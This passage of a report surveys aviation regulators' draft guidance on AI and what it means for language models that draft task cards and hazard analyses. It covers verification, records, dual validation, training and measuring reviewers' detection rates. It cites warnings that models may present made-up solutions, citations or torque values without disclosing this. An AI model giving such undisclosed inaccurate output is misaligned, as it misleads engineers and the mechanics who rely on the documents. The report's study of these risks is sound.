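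EASA's draft specifications cover two levels of AI. At Level 1, a system informs or advises a person, who makes every decision. At Level 2, a system can act by itself while a person supervises and can override it. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the draft deals with machine learning from labelled data (supervised) and unlabelled data (unsupervised). EASA plans to add generative AI later, so a company could not yet use these specifications to get a language model approved.

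In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it is initially limiting how critical an AI system can be and does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns that an AI system outside its intended operating conditions may hallucinate, offering made-up solutions without disclosing this to the user.

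According to 120magl, the draft also excludes AI verification tools whose results no person independently checks. A company presumably could not use the specifications to show that such a tool is acceptable. The exclusion does not permit companies to use these tools unchecked.

Even if EASA extended the draft to language models, parts of it would be a poor fit for tools that write documents. 120magl reports that the draft expresses the likelihood of a hazard per operational hour, which makes sense for a camera system that runs throughout a flight. A language model may run for only a few seconds to write a task card, but a wrong torque value on that card may mislead mechanics for years.

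A second proposal may matter more for documents. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that EASA planned it for 2026, to apply the general framework to the rules for each field of aviation. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the regulations it intends to amend, including those on aircraft design, maintenance and air operations, under which companies produce most of the documents this report discusses. However, the terms of reference do not mention drafting tools, and EASA's September 2026 list of recent work does not include a second proposal.

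The EU has since amended the underlying law, including both the AI Act and its basic aviation regulation. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on the amending regulation in June 2026, and the Official Journal of the European Union published the final text as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 24 July. NPA 2025-07 predates these amendments, so EASA may have to adjust it.

### Language models in EASA's draft guidance

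EASA sets out its thinking in a concept paper before it writes rules. Its rulemaking builds on Issue 02 of that paper, which covers only machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03, which is also non-binding. EASA (2026) says the new issue adds more AI techniques and Level 3, at which a system may operate with no person present. The comment period ended on 12 August.

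The new issue explicitly includes language models, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on its opening chapters. The issue would allow off-the-shelf models after careful evaluation of their performance, with strict limits on how critical the use is. EASA's usual approach is "learning assurance", in which the developer shows that the training data are correct, complete and representative. An airline that buys access to a commercial model usually can't examine its training data, so it has to rely much more on testing what the model does.

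In its concept paper, EASA also asks developers to define an operational domain, a precise description of the conditions a system can handle. For an assistant that reads manuals, the domain might be the mechanical chapters of the current A320 manual. A company that then used the assistant for the Hawker 800XP, on which models did much worse in the CAMB test, would be using it outside that domain. EASA wrote this requirement for built-in AI, but a company could easily apply it to an office tool.

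*AI-aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (Stoppa, 2025) presents a drafting framework that uses language models to help certify new kinds of engine. It includes a concept for making the data and the model transparent, to meet EASA's demands on trustworthiness. With this transparency, a reviewer can trace a sentence to its source, but still has to compare the two.

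### When EASA would want a tool qualified

EASA's clearest statement on office and engineering tools is in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors. EASA (2026) argues that an AI tool may not need qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". An organisation that relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This extends the principle behind DO-330 to approved organisations in general. EASA presents the paper as a contribution to international discussion, so it is advice. A separate EASA project on trustworthy AI tools, which Waller dates to 2024–2027, may lead to more detailed guidance. EASA (2025) also held a workshop on the subject.

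How long verification takes depends on what "fully" means. If it means comparing every statement with its source, a hypothetical document of 400 statements would take an engineer 6 hours and 40 minutes to verify at one minute per statement. If the model saved the engineer eight hours of writing, the net saving would be only 80 minutes. A company might therefore be tempted to check a sample and treat the whole document as verified.

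"Independently" matters just as much. It rules out a second check that relies on the same task card as the first.

A drafting assistant would presumably count as Level 1, because the engineer decides what to keep. But the level describes who has the authority to decide, not how people use that authority. The students in Skitka's experiment were free to ignore the aid but still followed most of its wrong instructions. EASA acknowledges that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. The role may not be realistic for a pilot who receives a summary of the NOTAMs shortly before departure, even though a person formally reviews the summary.

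### The FAA and the UK authority

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a non-binding plan. It mainly concerns the safety of AI in aviation products and operations, and distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. It also mentions that certification documents can be generated automatically. The ordinary rules still apply to these documents, so a company that submits a compliance report written by a model is as responsible for its content as if an engineer had written it.

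The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *The CAA's Response to Emerging AI-Enabled Automation* (2024) is a strategy for regulating AI and is also not binding. It names two main challenges: making sure that AI software is robust, and that people and AI work together with adequate trust in the AI's capabilities. Most of its examples are built-in systems, such as AI that helps to control an aircraft. The authority planned to develop mandates for new rules between 2026 and 2028.

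The strategy treats a machine learning system as deterministic if it stays "frozen" after training, and describes the industry's preference for such systems as reasonable. Most language models are frozen in this sense, but their answers can vary between runs. A company that wants consistent answers therefore has to test for consistency, even if the supplier promises never to change the model.

In 2026/27, the UK Civil Aviation Authority is mapping how the industry uses AI and clarifying which existing rules apply. Its web page on this work lists no requirements for tools that write documents. The authority is also testing AI for sorting and labelling the tens of thousands of occurrence reports it receives each month. These labels could help investigators find errors that came from a language model, but only if the reports record that a company used one and the labels include a category for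 it.

### New Zealand's advice to design organisations

New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority gives more practical advice on document writing. *AI Considerations* (Ray, 2026), a set of slides for design organisations dated 13 August, lists four possible uses of AI: generating designs, predicting how materials and parts will behave, simulation, and help with reports and data management.

Ray also distinguishes four roles for AI. A "tool" carries out specific commands. An "assistant" produces options, summaries or analysis, which a person verifies before deciding. A "collaborator" contributes to complex analysis and produces outputs that people rely on. A "role redefiner" decides or acts by itself while a person oversees it. A language model that drafts hazard analyses begins as an assistant but becomes a collaborator if engineers stop verifying its drafts. This can happen without any change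 to the software, so a company that classifies the tool only when it buys it may miss the change in role.

The slides suggest keeping records and making checks at four stages:

- **Setting up:** specify the AI tool or model, note its version and configuration, and record its training data, their origin and the key parameters.
- **Running:** record who ran the model, when and for what purpose. If AI informs a decision, record that explicitly.
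- **Reviewing:** record human review and sign-off of AI-generated outputs, and apply the standard checks for errors, bias, quality and compliance.
- **Managing change:** revalidate if the model changes, watch for a gradual drift in its behaviour, and monitor human reliance and misuse.

Ray calls these "potential" considerations, so they are advice. The slides also connect AI use to design organisations' existing duties, such as controlling design data and having qualified people verify designs independently. Those duties apply whatever tool the engineer uses.

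The advice lists both over-reliance and under-reliance as risks. Ray also warns that people can justify a decision by saying "the tool suggested it", and recommends a clear chain of decisions that leads back to people.

According to one of the slides, most errors in AI-assisted decisions stem from human failure rather than the AI. This is a poor guide to preventing errors, because both can fail at once. When a model generates a fake citation and an engineer accepts it, the company could have prevented the error by improving either the model's draft or the engineer's review.

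### Signatures and second checks

A signature shows that someone accepted a document, but not how they checked it. In an experiment by Mosier and colleagues, making pilots accountable did not clearly reduce their errors. A sign-off requirement therefore protects against a circular that a language model invented only if the reviewer looks it up.

A company's review form could require reviewers to enter their name, the manual page, the revision date and the serial numbers the page applies to. This would give reviewers a reason to open the manual, and an auditor could repeat the comparison. For a hazard analysis, reviewers might attach a short list of the hazards they expected before reading the draft. No published experiment seems to have tested such a form, and reviewers could get around it by copying the details from the model's own citation.

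To counter automation bias, Ray recommends "dual validation", in which a person signs off the output and an independent model checks it. If that model is also a language model, it may make the same mistakes as the first and wrongly confirm them. Nearly all the models shared a mistake on Pre-Flight's question about safety cones. Where the manual supplies the answer, ordinary software that compares each torque value with the current manual is a better second check, because it doesn't rely on patterns from training text.

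### Records of the model and its version

Recording the model's version helps somebody who finds an error work out where else it might be, though it doesn't catch errors while the engineer is writing. Suppose a repair organisation has 5,000 task cards and discovers that one version of a model sometimes swaps digits when it copies from tables. If the records show that this version drafted 400 of the cards, the organisation can recheck those instead of all 5,000.

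The version alone may not explain the error, though, because the assistant may have searched an outdated copy of the manual. The company would need to know which passages the search returned and from which revision. Ray's list does not mention these passages, the user's instructions or the model's original draft. A company that kept all three could work out whether the search, the model or the user caused the error.

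Recording the training data is less practical, because suppliers of commercial models rarely disclose them in full.

Records also miss any use that engineers don't report, such as pasting a paragraph into a chatbot on a personal phone. Ray cites a 2024 figure from PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, that about 67% of engineers report using AI or machine learning tools informally in design or analysis. Ray doesn't identify the respondents or the tools in the slides, so the figure is only a rough indication. A company that bans informal use without offering an approved tool may have worse records than one that permits it and asks engineers to declare it.

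GPT-5.4 scored lower on Pre-Flight than the older GPT-5, which gives some support to Ray's advice to revalidate after a model changes. The difference could be due to chance, but it is reason enough not to assume that an update is an improvement.

### Training in AI

Training has better experimental support than a reminder to check. In Skitka's experiment, students who had a lesson on automation bias followed about a third fewer wrong instructions but did not miss fewer events. By analogy, AI training might help an engineer question a false torque value but do little to help them notice a missing hazard. Noticing the hazard requires knowing how a thruster and its software can fail, which a course on language models will not teach.

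Ray cites research finding that structured training in AI and human factors "sharply" reduces misuse errors. Skitka's result is more modest and comes from a test given right after the lesson. Ray also recommends critical-thinking exercises in recurrent training, which at least addresses the risk that the effect of a single lesson will wear off.

In the EU, training may be a legal requirement. Halldale quotes Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, who points out that Article 4 of the AI Act requires staff to have sufficient AI literacy. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, so companies should check the article's current wording before relying on this description.

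The demands would do different things for the false torque value, the invented circular, the procedure for the wrong aircraft and the missing hazard:

| Demand | Torque, circular or wrong procedure | Missing hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Catches it if the signer opens the source and checks that it applies | Catches it only if the signer thinks of the hazard |
| Record of the model and version | Does not catch it, but helps find similar errors later | Does not catch it, but identifies other analyses to recheck |
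| AI training | May make the reviewer more likely to check | Probably helps little without knowledge of the system |

These entries are inferences from the cockpit experiments and from how documents are checked. None of the authorities' texts discussed here reports that its demands were tested on aerospace documents.

### Monitoring reliance

Of all Ray's suggestions, monitoring reliance comes closest to the problem of over-reliance, but the slides don't explain how to do it. A questionnaire about trust would be cheap, though it would not show which errors people accept. A company could also count how often engineers correct the model's statements. If they correct every error they find and change nothing else, then

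correction rate = error rate × detection rate

The same correction rate can result from a good model with careful reviewers or a poor model with careless ones. In this invented example, both documents contain 400 statements:

| | Error rate | Detection rate | Corrections | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, careful review | 0.5% | 90% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Poor model, careless review | 2% | 22.5% | 1.8 | 6.2 |

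A manager can't tell the two situations apart from an average of 1.8 corrections per document, although the second leaves about 30 times as many errors. A drop in corrections after an update is equally ambiguous.

A company can separate the two rates by planting known errors in practice documents, because it then knows how many there were to find. If reviewers together find 70 of 100 planted errors, their detection rate is about 70%, with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points if the errors are independent, which is precise enough to reveal a fall from 90%. The planted errors should include missing steps and procedures for the wrong aircraft, because swapped digits alone would overstate the detection rate.

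Reviewers who know they are taking a test will probably look harder than usual, so the result is likely to be too favourable. Hiding the errors in live drafts would be more realistic, but the company would have to remove every planted error before approval, including any its reviewers had missed.
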